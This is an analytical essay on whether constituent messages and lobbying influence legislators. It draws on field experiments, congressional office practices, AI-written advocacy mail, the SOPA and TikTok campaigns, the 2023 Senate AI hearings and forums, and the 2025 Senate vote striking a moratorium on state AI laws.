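| Date and subject | Who supplied the research | Sign of support | Effect (standard error) |
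|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, 16 bills for veterans | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring the bill | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016, two higher-education programmes | A college's lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017, the same two programmes | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support | −0.9 (1.7) |
| March 2018, student aid | President of a trade association, by email | Tweeting support | 0.0 (0.0) |

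The veterans experiment is the most informative of the four. The advocate was himself a disabled veteran, knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so an effect as large as the one in Michigan is very unlikely. The tweeting experiments are harder to interpret because fewer than 4 percent of legislators in any group tweeted, and none did in 2018. In the 2016 and 2017 versions, the lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet and varied only who received the research sheet. So in those two tests the sheet added nothing to the request, but they can't show whether the request itself had any effect.

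In the veterans experiment, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefings to a different set of legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had covered, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. But by chance the staffer had briefed legislators on two bills that were popular anyway. Once Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect fell to 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. They conclude that staffers may have more credibility than outside advocates. Stronger support for this conclusion comes from a separate experiment with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points.

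Lobbyists do more than supply facts, and they may succeed in other ways. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others (2022) in which lobbying a legislator's aide over dinner changed the legislator's public position, but lobbying the aide in the capitol building did not. They also note that their own lobbyists got involved after the bills were written. Lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill or whether a committee takes it up.

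### From a New Hampshire district to a congressional one

New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each representing about 3,000 people, so three emails amounted to one for every thousand residents. A US House district is far larger. A chief of staff interviewed for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* put his at about 719,000 people, and the average is now somewhat higher. At the same rate per resident, a campaign would need

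$$\frac{3 \text{ emails}}{3{,}000 \text{ residents}} \times 720{,}000 \text{ residents} = 720 \text{ emails}$$

for each member it hoped to influence. In 2013 a congressional office typically received between 1,000 and 1,500 messages a week on all subjects, so 720 about one bill would have stood out.

The calculation assumes that the effect depends on the number of messages per resident, which the Michigan experiment gives reason to doubt. A member of Michigan's House represents about 90,000 people. Scaling up the smallest group's 22 calls in the same way gives about 175 for a US House district, a quarter of the New Hampshire figure. If the effect comes from hearing from anybody at all on a neglected subject, as Bergan suspects, the number needed may have little to do with population. A few dozen messages could then be enough on an obscure bill, while several thousand might have no effect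 on a well-known one.

The effect may not carry over to Congress, however many messages constituents send. A New Hampshire representative has almost no personal staff, probably reads the emails directly and may recognise the names. In Congress, a junior aide usually reads messages first, and the member may see only a count. Members of Congress are also more likely to have already taken a public position on a bill, or to have a party leader who expects their vote. Well-organised opponents can also generate messages, which leaves the office free to side with either group.

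Three emails would be less of a novelty in New Hampshire today than they were during Bergan's experiment. According to Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?*, House committees held 963 hearings that invited online testimony in 2025, and people signed in to register an opinion more than 170,000 times, an average of 179 per bill. Legislators told Citizens Count that their colleagues disregard these online submissions. Signing in on a website takes less effort than writing to one's own representative, so the two aren't equivalent.

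### Contact and the decision to hold a hearing

All these experiments began with an existing bill or budget item and measured votes, cosponsorship or tweets. None tested whether constituents can get a committee to hold a hearing, and such an experiment would be hard to design. The US House has about 20 standing committees and only a few have a strong claim to jurisdiction over AI, so a researcher who randomly assigned their chairs to receive calls would have too few cases to detect anything but a very large effect. Most people who want the hearing would also live outside the chair's district.

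A hearing may be harder for constituents to obtain than a yes vote, even though a chair can schedule one alone. Once a vote is called, every member has to decide how to vote, whether or not constituents have contacted them. A request for a hearing competes with everything else the chair could do that week, and the chair can ignore it without leaving a record.

The best evidence on agenda decisions concerns organised groups and comes from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where public records show which groups supported or opposed each bill. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used these records and found no sign that lobbying won committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Lobbying against a bill predicted the outcome better than lobbying for it. The study is observational, and groups may save their effort for bills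 whose prospects they can already judge. Together with the null results of Camp and colleagues, though, it suggests that experiments on votes may miss the stage at which lobbyists have the most influence. This is discouraging for people who want AI legislation, because companies that oppose a bill need only persuade a chair to leave it off the schedule.

Interviews offer some evidence that constituents can affect attention too. *Turning Out the Grassroots* draws on 21 long interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff in state capitals, and 22 with interns. It concludes that letters, calls and lobbying days focus attention on environmental bills and turn them into public issues, while email is modestly effective, and only under rare conditions. Many of the interviewees organise such campaigns for a living and so have reasons to believe in them, but staff who receive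 the messages were interviewed too.

Advocates often start by asking for a meeting, and two experiments have tested how congressional staff respond to such requests. In an early laboratory study by Michelle Chin and colleagues, which Magee describes, 69 congressional schedulers and senior aides filled in a mock diary. Requests from constituents had a significant advantage, while requests from political action committees, which raise money for candidates, had none. In real offices, being a constituent may get a person a meeting, but donors are much more likely to see someone who can make a decision. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members, all of whom lived in the district and had given money to campaigns. The organisation randomly varied whether the request called them local constituents or local donors. Senior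 policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

### What a congressional office does with a message

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* gives the most detailed account of what happens to a message after it arrives. The researchers surveyed 101 senior congressional aides in 2016 and interviewed 18 in 2017, some of whom had also answered the survey. Nearly every office uses commercial software to log calls, emails and letters. Staff label each message by topic and position, and often use the address to screen out non-constituents. Some offices also record who came to a town hall meeting.

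Before a vote or a speech, aides search the database to see how many people have written about the subject and how many took each side. In 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act, one office sorted its messages into three groups: people who wanted to keep the law, people who thought the repeal bill did not go far enough, and people who supported the bill. A simple count of messages for and against would have combined the first two groups, even though they opposed the bill for opposite reasons. An office that keeps less careful records might count someone who writes that an AI bill is too weak as an opponent of regulation.

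The totals can influence which bills a member cosponsors and which issues the member spends time on, but they matter less on votes that divide the parties. In the survey, only about four in ten aides considered letters about a bill even somewhat representative of the district, yet nearly two thirds said they would probably mention the letters to the member.

In an experiment within the survey, aides imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, in similar or different wording, and answered three questions on a four-point scale. The table shows the change in the average answer, with standard errors in brackets.

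| Change in the letters | Likelihood of telling the member | Weight in advice on the bill | Seen as representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 20 | +0.92 (0.23) | +0.55 (0.19) | +0.46 (0.20) |
| From 20 to 200 | +0.44 (0.23) | +0.15 (0.19) | +0.21 (0.18) |
| Similar rather than different wording | −0.49 (0.22) | −0.46 (0.16) | −0.02 (0.17) |

Going from 2 letters to 20 made a clear difference on all three questions. Going from 20 to 200 made less difference, and for the second and third questions the change is too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the Michigan result, where the first 22 calls seemed to produce the whole effect. In another survey of congressional staff, about 70 percent said that fewer than 50 personal messages could lead an undecided office to consider a request. But aides were describing what they would do, and their answers may make them look more responsive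 than they are. Only about one in ten of those invited to the 2016 survey answered it.

Letters with similar wording scored about half a point lower on both likelihood of mention and weight, even though aides thought them no less representative. Aides apparently discounted form letters because sending one takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of how much the sender cares. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who had forgotten signing a form email and denied ever contacting the office. In the House, messages from advocacy groups' websites also arrive through a separate system, Communicating with Congress, which was meant to help offices sort them but may make them easier to ignore.

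Sending state legislators a large volume of messages may even be counterproductive. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey in which the number of messages had no effect on legislators' responsiveness on prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The paper's explanation is that email made each extra message almost free, so legislators stopped treating volume as a sign of concern and began considering whether they trusted the source. Many identical emails about an obscure bill look like the work of an organisation.

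Offices hear nothing about most bills. When that happens, aides phone people they think will have a view, usually at interest groups, businesses and local associations. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* calls this "provoked petitioning". Earlier work by the same researchers found that aides considered letters from employees of a large local company more representative of the district than letters from ordinary constituents or members of a citizens' group. On a technical AI bill, an office that has heard from no constituents may therefore learn what "the district" thinks from the companies the bill would regulate. This is probably the best argument for writing about obscure legislation, since a few personal letters would have little competition.

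### Mail written by AI

AI has made it harder for legislators' offices to recognise which messages took effort to write, and so to give those messages more weight. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner asked students to write advocacy letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. They used the letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that the researchers sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by the students and half by GPT-3. Legislators answered the two kinds at nearly the same rate, with a difference of about 2 percent overall and none on three of the six issues, according to the researchers' account for Brookings.

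A reply shows that an office did not discard the message, but it doesn't show that the message influenced anyone. Some legislators told the researchers afterwards that they could spot fakes by the lack of local detail, or because their districts were so small that they would have known the sender's name. A member of Congress with 720,000 constituents can't rely on recognizing names. GPT-3 is also very weak by 2026 standards, and a current model could add convincing local detail to every letter.

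Some AI-written mail comes from real people. In 2026 the operator of a Sydney go-kart track that was at risk of losing its lease appealed for help on social media. Supporters used AI to send the city council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record for a development application was 800. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) repeats the operator's boast that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. Many of the senders presumably did want to save the track, but the council could no longer judge how much each of them cared, because a long, well-argued letter now takes about as much effort as a signature.

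Congressional offices can still check whether a sender lives in the district. They have long discounted messages that look alike, but AI tools can word each of a thousand letters differently, so checking for similar wording will stop working. Offices will probably rely more on calls, visits and people they already know, which favours constituents with free time and groups with staff in Washington. These tools also make message totals harder to interpret, including those published by ControlAI, a group that organises messages to legislators about superintelligence. A large total shows that a group can reach many people, but an office will also want to know how many of them would have written without such tools.

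### Two mass campaigns: SOPA in 2012 and TikTok in 2024

Experiments with a few dozen messages per legislator can't show what happens when millions of people contact Congress within days. That has happened at least twice over internet legislation, both times after websites or apps with enormous audiences asked users to help stop a bill.

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have allowed court orders forcing American search engines, payment companies and other firms to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Their lead sponsors, Lamar Smith and Patrick Leahy, chaired their chambers' judiciary committees, and Leahy's committee had approved PIPA without opposition in May 2011. On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours in protest and showed American visitors how to contact their representatives. Google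 collected more than seven million signatures on a petition against the bills. The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress publicly supporting the bills and 31 opposing them before the protest, and 65 supporting and 101 opposing them the day after. On January 20 the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed the vote on PIPA and Smith put SOPA on hold, and neither bill ever passed.

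The bills were already under pressure before the protest. Google and other technology companies had been lobbying against them for months, the House committee had failed to finish its markup of SOPA in December, and the White House had criticised parts of the legislation four days before the shutdown. Those pressures might eventually have stopped the bills or forced large changes, but they don't easily explain why so many members announced their opposition within a day. The protesters also had an easier procedural task than people who want Congress to regulate AI, because they succeeded as soon as leaders declined to hold a vote, whereas passing regulation requires leaders to hold one.

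TikTok's users also tried to block a bill, and they failed. In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a bill that would force the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or see it banned in the United States. TikTok showed users a message urging them to stop the bill, asked for their postcode and gave them a button to call their representative. Calls overwhelmed many offices, and aides reported that a good number came from teenagers, some of whom did not seem to know what they were calling about. The committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, March 7, and the House passed it 352–65 six days later. Congress then attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on April 24.

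Some members said the calls had made them more determined to pass the bill. Its supporters argued that a company under the Chinese government's influence could use TikTok to manipulate American politics, and TikTok had just shown how quickly it could mobilise its users against a bill in Congress. The calls probably changed few votes in either direction, because the bill had sponsors from both parties and members had received classified briefings on the app. Before the 2012 protest, many members had not thought much about online piracy, and they could change sides without breaking with their party or appearing weak on national security.

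## The 2023 Senate hearings and forums on AI

In 2023 the Senate began holding hearings on AI before it had any major bill for the public to support or oppose. By contrast, the millions of people who contacted Congress about SOPA and TikTok were responding to existing bills. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

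By mid-May 2023, about 27,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anyone in the world could sign, and the letter appealed to AI companies first and governments second, so senators could learn very little from the total about voters at home. A second open letter, in which AI scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, came out on May 30, after the Senate had held its best-known AI hearing.

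### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the hearing as chair of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He worked with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists 13 senators as present, four of them from outside the subcommittee.

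The three witnesses disagreed about what Congress should do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence of any company that broke safety standards. He also proposed independent audits and tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape its developer's control. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

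Hawley also asked about the six-month pause. Marcus had signed the letter but now preferred to hold back large-scale releases until developers could show their systems were safe. Altman said a fixed pause was the wrong approach. Blumenthal worried that rival countries would keep developing AI, and Senator Cory Booker said nobody was going to pause. None of the senators who discussed the pause clearly supported it.

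### More hearings and a licensing framework

Blumenthal and Hawley held a second hearing in July and a third on September 12. Days before the third, they published a one-page framework for a law. It would require companies building advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. That body would audit the companies and run a licensing system, as Altman had suggested. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue, as Hawley had suggested.

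But it was an outline, and the two senators did not turn it into a bill during that Congress. They did introduce a narrower bill to clarify that generative AI is not covered by Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected.

The subcommittee held six hearings in this series by September 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six and writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her own list of the 21 witnesses is more mixed:

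| Witness's background, from Leach's list | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Research or academia, with a current industry tie | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, no industry tie listed | 4 |
| News media and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Eleven of the 21 witnesses had at least a partial current tie to the industry, including seven of the nine who testified in the three 2023 hearings. None of the 21 testified as an ordinary member of the public.

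Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's view of AI as hugely beneficial, impossible to stop and vital to national strength, and that this ruled out stricter laws. One of her examples is persuasive. In May Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but in July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Another example counts against her argument. She quotes an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle and notes that Booker used the same image, but Booker did so in May, four months before the executive testified. Senators also heard from three witnesses who had publicly backed a pause by signing the pause letter (Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell). Some senators may already have held the industry's view before the hearings began.

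### Schumer's closed forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums". According to VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall, says Schumer*, he thought ordinary hearings, which center on senators' questions, would not work for a subject this complex. He hosted nine forums between September 13 and December 6 with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators invited the guests and closed the forums to the press.

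Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, recorded who attended the forums. More than 65 senators came to the first one to hear 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but the senators were not allowed to ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, but the guest lists then became more balanced. Of the 108 people at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from academia. Miller's figures for the last three forums bring the total for all nine to 165 guest places.

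Fewer senators came as the guest lists broadened. Only two besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, which was held on December 6. Schumer began it by asking each of the 17 guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to disaster. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake.

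In late November Schumer was still promising legislation within months. After the last forum Rounds said it was now up to the committees to decide what interested them. On May 15, 2024, the four hosts published a 31-page roadmap, described in Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. According to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, the senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, the roadmap's most concrete figure, and presented their recommendations as a starting point. They left writing new rules to the committees.

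### Whether constituents played a part

Nobody appears to have published figures on how much mail about AI congressional offices received in 2023, so the best evidence is what members said and did. At the May hearing, no senator mentioned a call or letter from a constituent about AI. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee came closest, describing a visit to the Nashville Technology Council, where people from healthcare, finance and other industries told her how they hoped to use AI and what concerned them. Several senators talked about what ChatGPT had written for them or their staff. Blumenthal and Booker said they had met Altman privately. Blumenthal added ten outside documents to the record, nine from organisations or companies and one from an individual member of the union for workers at Google's parent company.

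Schumer cited public opinion when he opened the forum on elections, pointing to an Associated Press survey in which nearly six in ten adults feared that AI would spread false information in the 2024 campaign. In a written statement for the same forum, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, described mass messages to government as a danger. In 2017 bots had sent a federal agency millions of comments in the names of fake constituents, and he warned that newer AI could make such campaigns harder to deal with.

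Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reports that more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer shortly before the first forum, asking to be included. He replied in a floor speech that the group of participants was already balanced. Schumer had already scheduled the forum when the artists wrote, so their letter can't explain why he held it.

Constituents may still have had some influence. Senators seldom cite constituent mail as a reason for acting during a hearing, and the roadmap's sponsors claimed "hundreds of stakeholder meetings" in a press release, reprinted in Giant FM's *Following Historic AI Insight Forums Over the Past Year*, that does not break down who attended. But other causes are enough to explain the timing. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".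 Senators from both parties said Congress had made mistakes on social media and should not repeat them with AI. OpenAI and IBM were also willing to testify, which makes a hearing easier to arrange and more likely to attract media coverage.

The hearing took place less than six months after ChatGPT's release, so a new technology can get Congress's attention quickly without mass pressure. This fits the idea that actions needing few approvals come first. Later campaigners therefore can't take credit for a hearing just because they asked for one. Constituent pressure might have had more effect on who testified and which proposals senators took seriously, since Blumenthal and Schumer decided both with little sign of public involvement.

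### Why no general AI safety law followed

The Brennan Center counted more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law, according to the VCU Wilder School. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* covers only certain kinds of bill, such as those that would restrict high-risk AI or require companies to evaluate their systems. Congress passed some narrower provisions on AI, mostly inside larger laws such as the annual defence bill. But as of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

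The simplest explanation is that supporters of regulation never agreed on a bill. At the first forum every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, but the question did not address the disagreements over licences, lawsuits and a new agency that had been obvious in May. Members also made competing proposals on smaller matters. In January 2024, Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* counted six separate proposals to make companies disclose AI-generated content.

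Divided jurisdiction made agreement harder. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* counts more than two dozen congressional committees with a claim to some part of AI. In the week of Schumer's first forum, the Senate's commerce and homeland security committees each held an AI hearing, as did Blumenthal's subcommittee. As majority leader, Schumer was one of the few people who could push committees towards a single bill. His forums looked like an attempt to do so, but in the end he returned the subject to the committees.

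Industry opposition is a weaker explanation by itself, because companies wanted different things. Altman asked for licences, and IBM opposed a new agency. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a guest at the second forum, had published a manifesto a week earlier that appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Blumenthal had warned in May that industries often say they favour rules and then object to every specific one. Companies may well have done this in private, where it would leave little evidence. But a bill could fail even with a large company behind it. Microsoft endorsed a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in political advertising. Schumer had called AI in elections one of his highest priorities, and the Senate Rules Committee approved the bill the day he published the roadmap, but the full Senate never voted on it.

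Congress also had little time to pass a law, because the roadmap came out less than six months before the 2024 elections, and any bill had to pass a Republican-controlled House. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, may have made a law seem less urgent, although one guest at a forum two days later told Miller that the order had no effect on the discussion. Lack of time can't fully explain why no law passed, because the same Congress passed the TikTok law in under two months in the spring of 2024. That bill had three advantages that general AI regulation lacked: one agreed purpose, a single lead committee in the House and a national security argument that both parties accepted.

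The last explanation is that senators faced no political penalty for failing to act. Even in 2026, hardly anyone polled named AI as the country's most important problem, and no senator is known to have lost a seat for failing to regulate it. But there is no direct evidence for this explanation, such as a staff member saying that leaders dropped a bill because voters would not notice. The TikTok law shows that Congress can act without pressure from voters, and even against a flood of calls. The lack of a penalty was therefore probably less a separate cause of inaction than a reason leaders could leave their disagreements unsettled. Voters would also have found it difficult to punish inaction. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan, for example, had no bill number that a constituent calling in late 2023 could cite.

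## The defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws

While Congress passed no general AI law, state legislatures passed many narrower ones. In 2024 Tennessee protected musicians' voices from AI imitation, and Colorado set rules for AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Technology companies objected that they would have to follow different rules in each state. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill.

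Polls showed that most voters opposed the moratorium, and opponents said that thousands of people contacted their senators about it. It is harder to show that public pressure defeated the moratorium, because Republican governors, the Senate's budget rules and the president's silence also helped its opponents.

### From the House to the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium in 2024. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee then put it in the budget bill. This improved its chances because few Republicans would want to sink a bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts, and a budget reconciliation bill could pass the Senate without 60 votes.

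Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium from the bill, but the Rules Committee blocked her attempt, so the House never voted on the moratorium separately. The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, said on June 3 that she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill. She threatened to vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it.

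The moratorium's first obstacle in the Senate was the Byrd rule, which bars non-budget provisions from reconciliation bills. The House text paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that nobody could seriously call a nationwide ban a necessary condition of that spending. Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on grants to states. States would have to comply to receive money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, which would get another $500 million under the bill (Inside Global Tech, *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill*, 2025).

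The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version but then reopened her review. Democrats feared that states could lose their share of the full $42 billion. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports her June 27 ruling that the condition could apply only to the new $500 million.

| Version | Length | States it would bind | Notable exceptions |
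|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | All | Laws with criminal penalties |
| Cruz's first Senate text, June | 10 years | Those taking broadband money, with the amount at stake in dispute | Not the main point of dispute |
| After the ruling of June 27 | 10 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | Not the main point of dispute |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 29–30 | 5 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | Some general laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses |

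### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had raised Nashville's concerns at the 2023 hearing, objected to the moratorium from the start. In May she said that Tennessee needed its protections for artists until Congress passed a national law. Over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, which seemed to have enough votes on the morning of Monday, June 30.

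The deal's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), exempted general laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or image, but only if they regulated AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A state could not know in advance how a court would read those words. A law that required chatbot companies to do more to protect children than other companies had to do might have failed the test. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, 130 organisations made this objection in a letter, Cruz refused to remove the phrase, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal.

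The penalty was just as unclear. The text set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk purchases, which left $475 million. If 50 states had shared it equally, each would have received $9.5 million, a sum that California could easily have refused to keep enforcing its laws. But another clause would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted new money and then broke the pause, and it did not clearly limit the department to the new money. Rural states had the most reason to worry, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that Cruz's decision to tie AI to broadband backfired.

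At about 8 p.m. on Monday Blackburn announced that she could not accept the provision. An hour later she and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, filed an amendment to strike it. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them. Around 4 a.m. Cruz withdrew the compromise, said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn insisted on a roll call. Cruz and every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to strike the moratorium. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

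### What constituents did

Opponents of the moratorium had organised well before that night. By June 17 more than 60,000 people had signed a petition against it, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, ran the campaign with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. Most of the supporting groups work on children's safety, privacy or consumer rights, though some work on AI risk.

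Polls on the moratorium itself gave senators better information than general questions about AI. Public Citizen reports that nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed the moratorium in a May survey by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media. Polling by the same two organizations also found that more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording strongly encourages agreement, so the lower figure is more reliable. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports similar opposition among 763 people who had voted in 2024. None of these questions measured how important the issue was to voters.

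Most of the calls came on the last day. Mike Davis, who runs a conservative legal group called the Article III Project, went on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room* on Monday morning and told viewers to phone their senators. By his own count of the campaign, "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators". If these were divided equally among the 53 Republican senators, each office would have received about 170 contacts from 57 people. A few dozen personal messages can be enough to get an office's attention on an obscure bill, but they may have carried less weight here, because the moratorium was no longer obscure by June 30 and a senator's office serves a whole state.

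The timing is the strongest evidence that the calls mattered. Six weeks of petitions and letters had not removed the moratorium, and Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes the head of Common Sense Media as saying that it had looked likely to survive just hours before the vote. Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit. But besides stirring up callers, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone that day and promised her his audience's support, and Davis lobbied Trump's aides, neither of which an ordinary constituent could do. Blackburn's office also disputes that Bannon persuaded her to leave the deal.

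### Other explanations for the vote

State officials, many of them Republicans, lobbied hard against the moratorium, which would have taken power from them. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn had particular reason to listen. Tennessee's governor signed the governors' letter, its attorney general publicly supported her amendment, and five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor herself. The officials' letters may have partly reflected public opinion, because these officials answer to the same voters as senators. Nothing in the record separates the influence of the officials from that of public opinion.

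The Byrd rule helped the opponents indirectly. It pushed Cruz into tying AI to broadband money, which alarmed states that had little interest in AI. The rule did not kill the moratorium, because the parliamentarian never ruled the final approach out of order. Reconciliation also lets senators force votes on amendments in a long session known as a vote-a-rama, a chance Rivas did not have in the House.

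The opponents of the moratorium needed far fewer than 99 votes. All 47 Democrats and allied independents were likely to vote for the amendment, and a tie would have defeated it, so four Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already declared their opposition, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Ron Johnson as another opponent. With Blackburn and Collins, the opponents had a probable majority by Monday night. The other Republicans could no longer save the moratorium, and voting for it would only have put them on record against their governors. Cruz's vote against his own proposal is the clearest sign that not all 99 votes came from senators who opposed the moratorium.

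Public support from Trump might have kept some senators behind the compromise. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called it "a terrific agreement", but Trump never said so in public. Davis claims he texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., but none came.

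The best-documented immediate cause is therefore a dispute over wording between two Republican senators. The calls probably made it safer for Blackburn to leave the deal and more uncomfortable for her colleagues to defend it. Visible support at home could matter especially to a senator who breaks with her party at the last minute, but it would be too much to say that the calls decided the vote.

Very little of the argument concerned AI safety in the narrow sense. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, focuses on children and on Tennessee's creative artists, who risked losing the protection of a state law. The compromise exempted some laws protecting both groups, but not laws aimed at catastrophic risks.

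### State laws on frontier AI

The vote left states free to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and companies that break it can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

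New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the US Senate was still debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027.

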